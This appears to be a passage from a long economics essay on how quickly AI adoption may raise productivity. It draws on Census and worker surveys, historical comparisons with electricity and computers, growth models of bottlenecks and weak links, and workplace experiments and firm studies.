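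The 18% comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The Bureau divides about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and questions each group every 12 weeks. Only about 10% responded over the winter of 2025–26, but that still gave some 117,000 answers.

Until November 2025, the Bureau asked in this survey whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "in any of its business functions", and the share answering yes jumped from about 10% in September to 17% in November. Joining the two series therefore shows a surge that mostly didn't happen. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports another change in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial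 Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". That change seems to have made little difference. The share was 24.6% just before it and 25.0% a month later, according to the Bureau's figures as tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Most businesses that use AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of those using it in the winter of 2025–26 did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, not to take over any task entirely or create new ones.

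Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask workers instead. Their quarterly Real-Time Population Survey covers about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, recruited from a paid online panel and weighted to match official employment data. The share of employed respondents who answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic database.

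The same survey gives much lower figures for heavier use. Most of the figures below come from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and the one for daily use comes from Allen.

| Measure of generative AI use at work | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use it at all | Q2 2026 | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it in the last week | Q2 2026 | 39.2% |
| Workers who used it every day in the last week | November 2025 | 12% |
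| Work hours in which people used it | Q2 2026 | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved, by workers' own estimates | Q2 2026 | 2.2% |

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call this pattern "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But at most 70% of the people doing any given task used AI for it, so people with nearly identical work differ widely in whether they use it.

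The share of work hours in which people use AI is the best figure to compare with electric motors, because it measures how much of the work involves the technology. Motors supplied about 5% of factory power in 1899, some 16 years after the first factory motor. AI reached a similar share of work hours within four years of ChatGPT's release. From that level, AI's share grew by about 28% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, compared with about 17% a year for motors between 1899 and 1909. If AI keeps up that pace, people will use it in half of all work hours by about 2035. The comparison is rough, since an hour in which someone consults a chatbot may depend on AI much less than a loom depends on its motor.

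### The case for a short lag

A factory owner in 1900 often had to build a power plant before he could run a motor. In 2022 most office workers already had a computer and an internet connection, so they could use ChatGPT as soon as OpenAI released it. Developers can improve a model for all its users overnight, whereas a factory had to replace its motors to get better ones. These advantages explain why AI reached so many workers so quickly. They do less to speed up reorganisation, which took factories a long time even where electricity was cheap.

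AI could help with that stage too, because it can write software to connect itself to a firm's records and teach people how to use it. Bick and colleagues find that workers whose jobs include tasks where AI use is common are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that learning to use AI takes some initial effort, after which each further use is easy. If so, workers should come to use AI for more of their tasks without any new invention. Nobody has yet shown that AI can redesign a whole organisation, where the difficulty is often getting people to agree to the change.

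AI is also getting cheaper to run. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models about three times more efficient each year, whereas the real price of electricity fell by only 10% a year even in 1912–20. Developers may keep some of the savings as profit or spend them on larger models, but the price of AI would still fall faster than electricity's did even if much of the savings never reached customers.

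Fast-growing revenue suggests that AI is worth something to its users. Carollo and colleagues report that companies developing AI models already account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 more than half of businesses paid for an AI product. The data come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, whose customers probably adopt software earlier than most firms. Payment is better evidence of value than a survey answer, because firms rarely keep paying for something useless. But revenue measures only what customers spend on AI, and TFP rises only if they gain more than they spend.

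### The case for a long lag

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a long lag in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and institutions. They argue that methods can improve very quickly, but people and institutions change their habits, rules and structures slowly. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

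Their strongest examples come from work where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. A hospital that has had this experience will reasonably test the next tool for longer, however good it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people are adopting AI faster than earlier technologies. Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that workplace use had spread about as fast as that of the personal computer, and overall use faster. Narayanan and Kapoor object that personal computers were expensive while anyone can try a chatbot for free, so the same adoption rate means less commitment. They are right about commitment, as the low share of hours confirms. But a low price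 is also a real reason for a technology to spread quickly, so the comparison shouldn't adjust for it.

The worker survey offers some support for the view that institutions are the obstacle. Bick and colleagues found little AI use in tasks involving care or safety, where workers or their employers may be liable for errors. Clerical workers used AI less than their tasks would predict, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules, while workers with a lot of autonomy used it more than predicted. These explanations are the researchers' interpretation, and clerical workers may instead have had less experience with new software.

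A heavily regulated industry can still adopt AI quickly for supporting tasks, even if it adopts it slowly in its main work. In the Census Bureau survey for early October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of businesses generally. Much of this use could be paperwork. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors use generative AI for tasks such as summarising patients' charts, but that radiologists find it hard to know how far to trust an AI diagnosis.

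Gains also take longer to arrive when a new technology can do only part of the work. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) cited Daniel Gross's study of farm tractors. Early tractors could do only some jobs on some crops, so many farmers still needed horses. Tractors spread widely only after manufacturers had made them more versatile. A firm may likewise have little reason to reorganise while it still needs its old staff and procedures for the work AI can't do.

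AI may also run short of electricity. Sytsma cites a projection that data centres worldwide will more than double their electricity use by 2030, to about as much as Japan uses today, and warns that new power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Baily and colleagues are less worried because the most efficient industrial supercomputers roughly doubled their energy efficiency in about three years and American electricity generation is set to grow. A shortage seems more likely to make long tasks by AI agents expensive than to stop people asking chatbots for help with a document. That could still delay the larger gains, since agents could save far more labour than chatbots.

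### A light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope

Baily and colleagues use three inventions to explain how long a gain can last. The light bulb made workplaces safer and easier to see in, but once every workplace had one, it stopped adding to growth. The dynamo kept leading to other inventions, such as new factory layouts, and each temporarily raised growth again. The microscope made research itself more productive, which they say can raise growth for longer still.

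"Generative AI at the Crossroads" concludes that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. The dynamo is its example of a general-purpose technology, which is widely used, leads to further inventions and keeps improving. The paper found wide use the hardest of these traits to establish for AI in 2025, when only about 9% of businesses reported using AI under the Census Bureau's old survey wording. Its examples of further inventions are programming assistants, better robots and systems that let designers generate many versions of a product at once. It expresses the most confidence about continuing improvement. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months up to 2024, and the price of a given amount of computing on Nvidia's graphics chips fell by 24% a year between 2007 and 2024.

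Their evidence for the microscope was weaker. Generative AI can fill in missing parts of scientific images, analyse large collections of text and draft papers. One automated system, The AI Scientist, could produce a paper for about $15, but independent reviewers found that coding errors had ruined five of its 12 experiments. Baily and colleagues also withdrew their reference to a study that claimed large gains in materials research, after the author's university questioned it. The mathematical proofs of 2026 and METR's study of Anthropic have since greatly strengthened the case for fields that need little laboratory work.

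Even so, AI could be a research tool like the microscope and still not reverse the slowdown. Baily and colleagues' list of inventions that improved research includes the mainframe computer (1964), the internet's communication rules (1975), the personal computer (1981) and machine learning (1998). TFP grew slowly for most of the time researchers were adopting them. Either these tools helped research less than they seemed to, or research problems got harder fast enough to cancel the benefit.

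The semi-endogenous growth model shows how this can happen. Suppose technology grows by 1% a year, and AI doubles the productivity of research once. Growth jumps to 2%, but ideas then get harder to find sooner than they would have, and the extra growth fades. With β at 3, it falls to half a point after about 14 years, and technology ends up 26% more advanced than it would have been. With β at 3/4, the same fall takes about 54 years and technology ends up 2.5 times as advanced. A single improvement in research therefore has only a level effect, though it may last for most of a working life. For a growth effect, AI has to keep improving research:

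lasting rise in growth = yearly improvement in research productivity ÷ β

If β is 3, research productivity would have to improve by an extra 3% every year to raise growth by one percentage point. This is possible if AI models keep improving, but buying the current ones would not be enough.

AI also has to replace gains that are running out. In an earlier draft, Baily and colleagues pointed out that recent productivity growth still includes benefits from older information technology. More efficient production of that technology added 0.28 percentage points a year to growth in 2004–12. If that contribution disappeared, AI would have to add as much to keep growth where it was.

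### When the gains could become visible

The ranges below are for a one-percentage-point rise in annual TFP growth, somewhat smaller than the rise in the 1996–2003 revival. Each range begins when growth speeds up and ends four years later, when there would be enough data to confirm the increase.

| Assumption | Start year | Years until growth speeds up | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents spread as fast as chatbots did, and firms barely need to reorganise | 2026 | 4 | 2030–2034 |
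| The work hours that AI saves keep growing by 20% a year | 2026 | 8 | 2034–2038 |
| AI repeats the lag from the IBM personal computer (1981) to the revival (1995) | 2022 | 14 | 2036–2040 |
| AI repeats electricity's lag from regional power networks (1903) to the surge (1919) | 2022 | 16 | 2038–2042 |
| AI repeats electricity's lag from the first power stations (1881) to the surge (1919) | 2022 | 38 | 2060–2064 |

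The second row extends the trend in workers' estimates of the time AI saves them, which rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of work hours in a little under two years. If people use the saved time productively and labour's share of income is 60%, saving an extra 1% of hours raises TFP by about 0.6%. At the recent pace, that adds only about 0.2 percentage points to annual TFP growth. If the saving grows by 20% a year, it will reach about 9% of hours in 2034 and add a full percentage point to TFP growth that year. The trend rests on seven quarters of self-reported data, and it could easily slow as fewer simple tasks are left for AI to speed up.

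For the 2030 date to be right, the saving would have to grow by about 1.7% of all work hours each year, roughly five times as fast as it does now. AI agents that finish long tasks alone might make it grow that fast, but executives weren't expecting this at the start of 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over three years, or just under half a percent a year.

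The 2060 date looks too late, because much of electricity's 38-year lag was spent building power stations and networks, and the equivalents for AI largely exist already. The date also depends on the starting year. Counting from 2012, when the neural network AlexNet transformed image recognition, growth would speed up in 2050. The dates in the three middle rows are more plausible, because they allow time for reorganisation but not for building infrastructure from scratch. Those dates are close together, but this makes them look more certain than they are, because two of them rest on a single precedent each.

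These dates all assume a large gain. Sytsma cites forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2040. A rise of 1.5 points would be detectable within two years. Acemoglu estimates less than 0.07 points a year, and detecting a gain that small by the same rule would take more than 800 years of data. The full gain he expects could therefore arrive on time and still be undetectable in the national figures.

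## Whether the tasks AI cannot do will hold back the rest

AI's gains may stop growing as people use it for more of their work, because the more tasks AI takes over, the more output depends on the tasks it can't do, which economists call bottlenecks or weak links. Forecasts of when the gains will appear usually assume that they keep growing. Bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt runaway growth while people still do some essential work, but a much weaker reason to doubt a repeat of the 1990s productivity revival.

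### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how industries with slow productivity growth can slow growth in the whole economy. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, illustrates this with an economy that makes only information and handicrafts. Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, and people spend half their money on each. Overall productivity then grows by 5% a year. Information keeps getting cheaper, but if people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, its share of their spending falls. Once that share has fallen to a tenth, overall productivity grows by only 1% a year, even though productivity in information still grows by 10%.

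This happens if the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is below one. If it is above one, people spend a growing share of their money on information, and overall growth rises towards 10%. Nordhaus calls this case "growth euphoria". He looked for it in American data on 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. The categories that became relatively cheaper generally took a smaller share of spending, as Baumol would have predicted.

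Computers fit the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that information technology's share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Firms have far more computing power than they did in 2000, but it earns a smaller share of their income.

### How much partial automation can add

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to the tasks within production. In their model, which Trammell and Korinek restate in simple form, output requires many equally important tasks. People can do all of them, but machines can do only some.

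Suppose an economy has 100 workers and ten tasks, and each worker produces one unit of a task. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, output is the harmonic mean of the ten amounts, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. With ten workers on every task, that average is 1/10 and output is 10.

If unlimited machines do five of the tasks, those five add nothing to the average, which falls to 1/20, so output rises to 20. The 50 displaced workers can then move to the other five tasks, which doubles the amount of each and raises output to 40, four times the all-human level. Adding more machines cannot raise it further. If machines do nine of the tasks, all 100 workers can do the last one, and output reaches 1,000, a hundred times the all-human level.

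If tasks can't replace each other at all, output equals the amount of the scarcest task. Automating half the tasks then only doubles output, and automating nine tenths raises it tenfold. The whole gain comes from moving workers to the remaining tasks. The general formula, with b for the automated share of tasks and σ for the elasticity between tasks, is:

highest possible output ÷ all-human output = (1 ÷ (1 − b))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

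| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

An economy can get close to the cap with a limited number of machines. Suppose σ is one half, machines can do half the tasks, and there are ten machines for every worker, each as productive as a worker. Output is then 3.6 times the all-human level. The machines do half the tasks but earn only 9% of income, because their output has become so plentiful.

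These caps are relative to an economy with no machines, so they don't measure how much AI could add today. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The gain from AI now depends on how much of the remaining fifth it can do. With σ at one half, each halving of the tasks left to people quadruples the cap.

### Jones's weak links

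Charles Jones has done the most to quantify this argument. His term "weak links" draws on Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production. Kremer based the model partly on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed because a rubber seal became brittle in the cold. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, even though the computer can do them almost instantly.

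Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the economy's work and nothing else changed. If that work accounts for a share s of GDP, then:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. In Jones and Tonetti's model, infinite productivity at everything software does would raise GDP by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. They put all cognitive work at a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 19% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5, and by more than 200% if it is 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the same 19% from Jones's essay, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2. The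 elasticity therefore matters as much as how much work AI can do. The evidence for any particular value is indirect. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on studies of capital and labour, which in their model give only an upper limit for σ.

The formula also assumes that displaced workers don't take up other work. If everyone who did cognitive work could do the remaining human jobs as well as the people already in them, the same model would give a gain of about 48% instead of 19%. The true figure would lie between the two, since few accountants, for example, could quickly become good electricians.

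A gain of 19% is small for infinite productivity, but it is larger than the roughly 11% that the American revival added to TFP. Jones and Tonetti hold labour and capital constant, so the whole 19% is a rise in TFP. Spread over 20 years, it would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which was about 0.5% before the pandemic. AI could therefore substantially reverse the slowdown despite weak links, provided it can do nearly all cognitive work.

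Jones and Tonetti project growth with a model in which automation and invention speed each other up. They run it once with machines improving as they have in American business generally, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
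| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Level of income | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth accelerates in both cases, but in the first it accelerates too slowly for most people alive today to notice. Even in the second, the explosion takes decades, because the last few human tasks limit output until machines can do them.

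These numbers are provisional. The gain by 2060 in the slower case fell from 19% in Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft to 13% ten weeks later. They estimated the share of tasks that machines do by having ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did in each decade. If tasks moved to machines at half the estimated rate, the paper's minimum estimate of machines' advantage in business generally would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The faster case also starts with growth at twice its actual rate, so its dates are too early unless the economy speeds up immediately.

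The long-run outcome depends on whether people keep any essential tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. But in the slower case, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for 75 years, so during that time we could not tell from growth figures which path the economy was on.

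### Uneven progress among suppliers

Baumol's mechanism makes fast progress in one industry less and less valuable to the whole economy. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) suggest in *Bottlenecks* that uneven progress can also slow growth by making invention harder. A carmaker that wants to build a better electric car needs better batteries as well as better software. If batteries don't improve, advances in software lead to fewer new cars than they otherwise would.

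Acemoglu and colleagues tested this on 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. For each industry, they measured how much TFP growth varied among its suppliers. Where this variance was twice as large, the industry's own TFP grew about 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly. The variance also rose over the period. They estimate that if it had stayed at its 1977–87 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007 as it did.

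An industry and its suppliers might slow down together for some unrelated reason. To guard against this, Acemoglu and colleagues used technological trends in other countries to predict the variance among American suppliers, and got very similar results. They also found the pattern in patents, with industries that drew on unevenly advancing fields patenting less.

The result may still depend on the data. Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, object that the productivity figures differ greatly from those in other datasets and don't show the main turning points in American TFP growth. This is a serious problem because 1997–2007 includes most of the revival by most measures, so it is an odd decade in which to look for a slowdown. When Fernald and Piga repeated the analysis with better but less detailed data, uneven progress among suppliers seemed, if anything, to help. Their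 test doesn't refute the idea either, since broad industry groups can hide differences between individual suppliers, and the mechanism remains plausible but without solid evidence.

If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, AI that improves software much faster than everything else could slow invention in industries that also need better materials or machinery. Chicago Booth's *Is Productivity About to Skyrocket?* quotes the researchers' prediction of "a rapid takeoff in aggregate productivity" if the lagging industries catch up. AI that sped up research in chemistry or batteries might therefore raise TFP more than AI that wrote more code.

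### The reply from those who expect acceleration

Economists who take explosive growth seriously accept the caps but point out that they apply only while some tasks need people. As b in the formula approaches 1, the cap rises without limit, and full automation removes it.

Growth can also continue before automation is complete. Suppose machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and firms build enough machines to do them. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, output then grows at this rate:

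growth of output = x ÷ (1 − σ)

If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one half, output grows by 4% a year indefinitely, because the same workforce concentrates on ever fewer tasks. Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past growth fit this account. They find that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year after 1950, which implies growth of 2.4% if σ is 0.3. They also estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its later TFP growth.

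Weak links have been compatible with steady growth for a long time. The dispute is about whether AI will raise x. If x rose to 10%, output would grow by about 14% a year with σ at 0.3, provided firms built machines quickly enough. Otherwise, people would go on doing tasks that machines could do, and the economy would be short of machines instead of workers.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), blogger Bayesian Investor's reply to a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In newer runs of Jones and Tonetti's faster case, growth reaches 13% by then. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the gap to robots, expecting them to match a typical worker at general physical work around 2030, whereas Jones's slower case implies the 2040s or later. The blogger also objects that the data behind Jones's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the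 effect of AI that can learn many kinds of task.

That objection is reasonable for cognitive work, where AI has improved very quickly since 2023. The forecast for robots assumes that physical work will follow the same course, but there is much less evidence for this. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives the example of driverless cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after several finished a desert race organised by the American military's research agency. He also mentions radiologists. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

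Technology also creates new work for people, such as web development, which didn't exist in 1950. Trammell and Korinek concede that counting how many of today's tasks AI can do may lead us to badly underestimate the distance to full automation, because the list of tasks keeps growing. But they argue that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, and that machines with all of those abilities can also do any new task.

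This seems right about what machines can do, but people may want a human to do some work however capable machines become. Korinek's own examples include childcare, sport and religious services. If people spent a growing share of their income on such services, measured growth would slow, as in Trammell's example of food and string quartets. If they spent a shrinking share, these services would not hold back growth, just as horses do not hold back transport today.

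### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus proposed six signs that should appear in the statistics if machines were about to overcome these bottlenecks. Capital would become a good substitute for labour, productivity growth would rise, and capital would take a growing share of income. The stock of capital would grow faster than output, and information technology would make up a rapidly rising share of that stock. More productivity growth would go uncounted in the national accounts.

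Nordhaus concluded that an acceleration was not near. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, written when his paper was new, reports that four of the six signs pointed away from one, including slowing productivity growth. Trammell and Korinek report that one of them has extended the tests to 2025 and that the conclusions haven't changed. Information technology's share of capital isn't soaring, and they think other causes can easily explain the modest rise in capital's share of income.

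The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Trammell works, now updates a similar set of 12 indicators every month in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). In July 2026 the lab rated six of them neutral, including TFP growth and labour productivity growth. It rated four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and found no decisive evidence overall.

One of the two strong indicators is capital's share of income, which rises when the labour share falls. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, the labour share fell from about 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023. This large fall doesn't alter Nordhaus's conclusion, because most of it came before firms had generative AI, and at the same pace capital's share would not reach 100% until the 2170s. The lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so a share that keeps rising at its old rate can eventually be rated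 "strong" even though the trend hasn't steepened.

The lab also tracks the share of electronics spending that goes to capital at every stage of the supply chain. That share should rise early if machines are starting to build machines with little human help, but it is flat or falling slightly.

A falling labour share would be stronger evidence of acceleration if productivity growth and information technology's share of capital were also rising quickly. But a stable share wouldn't rule acceleration out. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth speeds up for decades while capital's share stays near 36%. Automating more tasks raises capital's share, but machines also get better at the tasks they already do, which lowers it by about as much.

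## What workplace experiments and company data show

AI saves people a lot of time on many single tasks but much less over a whole working week, and most firms have not yet noticed any effect on their productivity. One reason is that people still use AI in only a small share of their working hours. The effect on productivity also depends on whether colleagues can keep up with the faster work and on what people do with the time they save.

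### Single tasks

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reviews studies of writing, customer support, software development, accounting, law and translation. In these studies, AI cut task times by 15% to more than 50% and often improved the results, and less experienced workers gained most. The table describes five of the best-known studies, all of which tested AI systems that newer ones have since surpassed.

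| Work | Participants | AI system and date | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional writing | 453 professionals | ChatGPT, early 2023 | 40% less time per task |
| Management consulting | 758 consultants | GPT-4, 2023 | 12% more tasks finished, each about 25% faster |
| Customer support | 5,172 agents | Assistant based on GPT-3, 2020–21 | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Programming at three large companies | 4,867 programmers | Assistant that completes lines of code, 2022–23 | 26% more tasks finished |
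| Programming on open-source projects | 16 programmers | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 19% more time per task |

The results are in different units. The writing result is a 40% reduction in time per task, which is equivalent to completing 67% more tasks per hour. That is more than four times the gain in customer support.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support agents who used AI software that followed each chat and suggested replies. The company introduced the software in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. The least skilled agents improved by about a third. The best ones became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents who had used the software kept some of their improvement during outages, so they had apparently learned from it.

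The researchers think the software had picked up the habits of the best agents and passed them on to the others. This kind of gain is a level effect, so it stops adding to growth once the weaker agents have caught up. More capable systems may also help the best workers, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

The trial with consultants shows how much an average can depend on the tasks researchers choose. On one problem, picked because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without it.

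### Experienced programmers

METR ran the only trial in the table in which AI slowed people down. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. That is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

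METR's result is compatible with the 26% gain at the three companies, where less experienced programmers benefited more. METR's participants knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an assistant. The company estimate is also imprecise, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its data. Many programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and some who did take part left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. It also couldn't reliably measure the time spent on a task when someone ran several AI agents at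 once.

Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and does nothing for the others. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the true saving is 25%. If programmers withhold many of the tasks that AI speeds up, so that these make up only a quarter of the trial, the measured saving is 12.5%. Becker and colleagues therefore think the trial understates the benefit of AI. They also think AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 2025 slowdown was a sound result for the tools of that time, but it is poor evidence about current tools.

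### From faster coding to more software

A programmer who writes code faster may not finish products faster. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms using records of 300 million events, including code edits, entries in task-tracking software and calendar meetings. Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes at firms that had not.

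Coding assistants and AI agents both raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

This is the weak-links argument applied to a single team. Imas makes the same point about individual jobs in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*: a programmer who codes twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for reviews. Suppose a new feature takes four hours of coding, two of review and four of planning and meetings. If AI halves the coding time, the total falls from ten hours to eight, and the team can produce 25% more. If the new code also takes an extra hour to review, the total is nine hours and the gain is only 11%.

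Chen and Stratton's evidence is stronger than a survey because it records what people did. But it is not a randomised trial, since firms chose when to adopt. The firms were also all customers of a company that analyses engineering work, so they may be better managed than most. The bottleneck in reviewing may ease if AI takes over more of that work.

*The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) examines how much software engineering matters to the whole economy. The example above gives a rough sense of the scale, though it is not the paper's estimate. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. If programmers' time were its only cost, cutting that time from ten hours to nine would lower the cost by 10% and, by Hulten's theorem, give a one-time TFP gain of 0.2%. Cutting it to eight hours would give 0.4%, which is more than half of what Acemoglu expects from all uses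 of AI over ten years but a small fraction of the 11% gain from the American revival.

Software could contribute more if it kept getting cheaper. In 1995–2004, the makers of information technology added 0.36 percentage points a year more to productivity growth than they had before. For software alone to match that increase, its cost would have to fall by about 18% a year more than it otherwise would. The calculation leaves out any gains other firms might make by using cheaper software, and gains of that kind were the larger part of the 1990s revival.

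### What firms report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives around the start of 2026. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, nine in ten senior managers in the survey reported no measurable improvement in labour productivity, and executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week. They expected a 1.4% productivity gain over three years, about equally from higher output and lower employment.

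Such answers are better evidence against a large gain than against a small one. Sales per worker can easily change by several per cent in a year for reasons unrelated to AI, so few managers would notice a 1% gain from AI.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive answers from nearly 750 American executives. More than half of the firms had invested in AI. The executives reported gains in labour productivity, mostly in finance and high-skill services, and expected larger ones in 2026. However, the gains they perceived were larger than those the researchers could measure. The researchers suggest that revenue takes time to catch up, since a firm might design a product faster this year but not sell it until next year. This is plausible, but METR's programmers also perceived a gain when there was none. Later revenue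 figures should show whether the executives' gains were delayed or overestimated.

In this survey, the gains did not come mainly from firms giving each worker more equipment. Baslandze, McClure and colleagues conclude in another version of the paper that firms mostly rent AI instead of building it. The capital sits in the data centres of the companies that sell AI. A customer's sales per worker can rise simply because it has paid another firm to do some of the work, so we have to subtract the cost of that service before calling the rest a productivity gain.

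The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements on earnings calls. This is the weakest of the company evidence, because managers know that investors like to hear about AI.

In late 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful. They linked the answers to government data on pay and hours, so those figures didn't depend on self-reporting. In the first version of their paper, they found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

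But earnings and hours don't measure productivity. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, and very little of that reached their pay. Firms could have kept the benefit as profit, or workers could have had a slightly easier week. The study is strong evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not transform these jobs, and it shows how far the gains in ordinary work can fall below those in experiments. It doesn't cover the agents that firms have started using since.

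### Whether better firms simply adopt more AI

The most encouraging company data come from *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026), which measures a firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills, from machine learning to generative AI and agents. Long (2026) gives the main figures in *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point*. At firms where the share of employees with AI skills rose one standard deviation faster between 2018 and 2024, TFP grew by 7.5 percentage points more over the six years, or about 1.25 points a year, and sales per worker grew by 6.2 points more.

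Well-run firms may be quicker to hire AI specialists. McElheran and colleagues found that American factories that used more AI were also larger and better equipped. Babina and colleagues' study is less exposed to this problem because it compares firms' growth rather than their productivity levels. Its result also holds after controlling for earlier productivity trends, acquisitions, offshoring, and pandemic and industry-specific shocks.

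The timing is the best evidence that AI itself contributed. Babina and colleagues find no link between AI investment and productivity growth over the previous decade. If good management alone explained both AI investment and productivity growth, the two should have been linked then too. The link's later appearance also fits the productivity J-curve.

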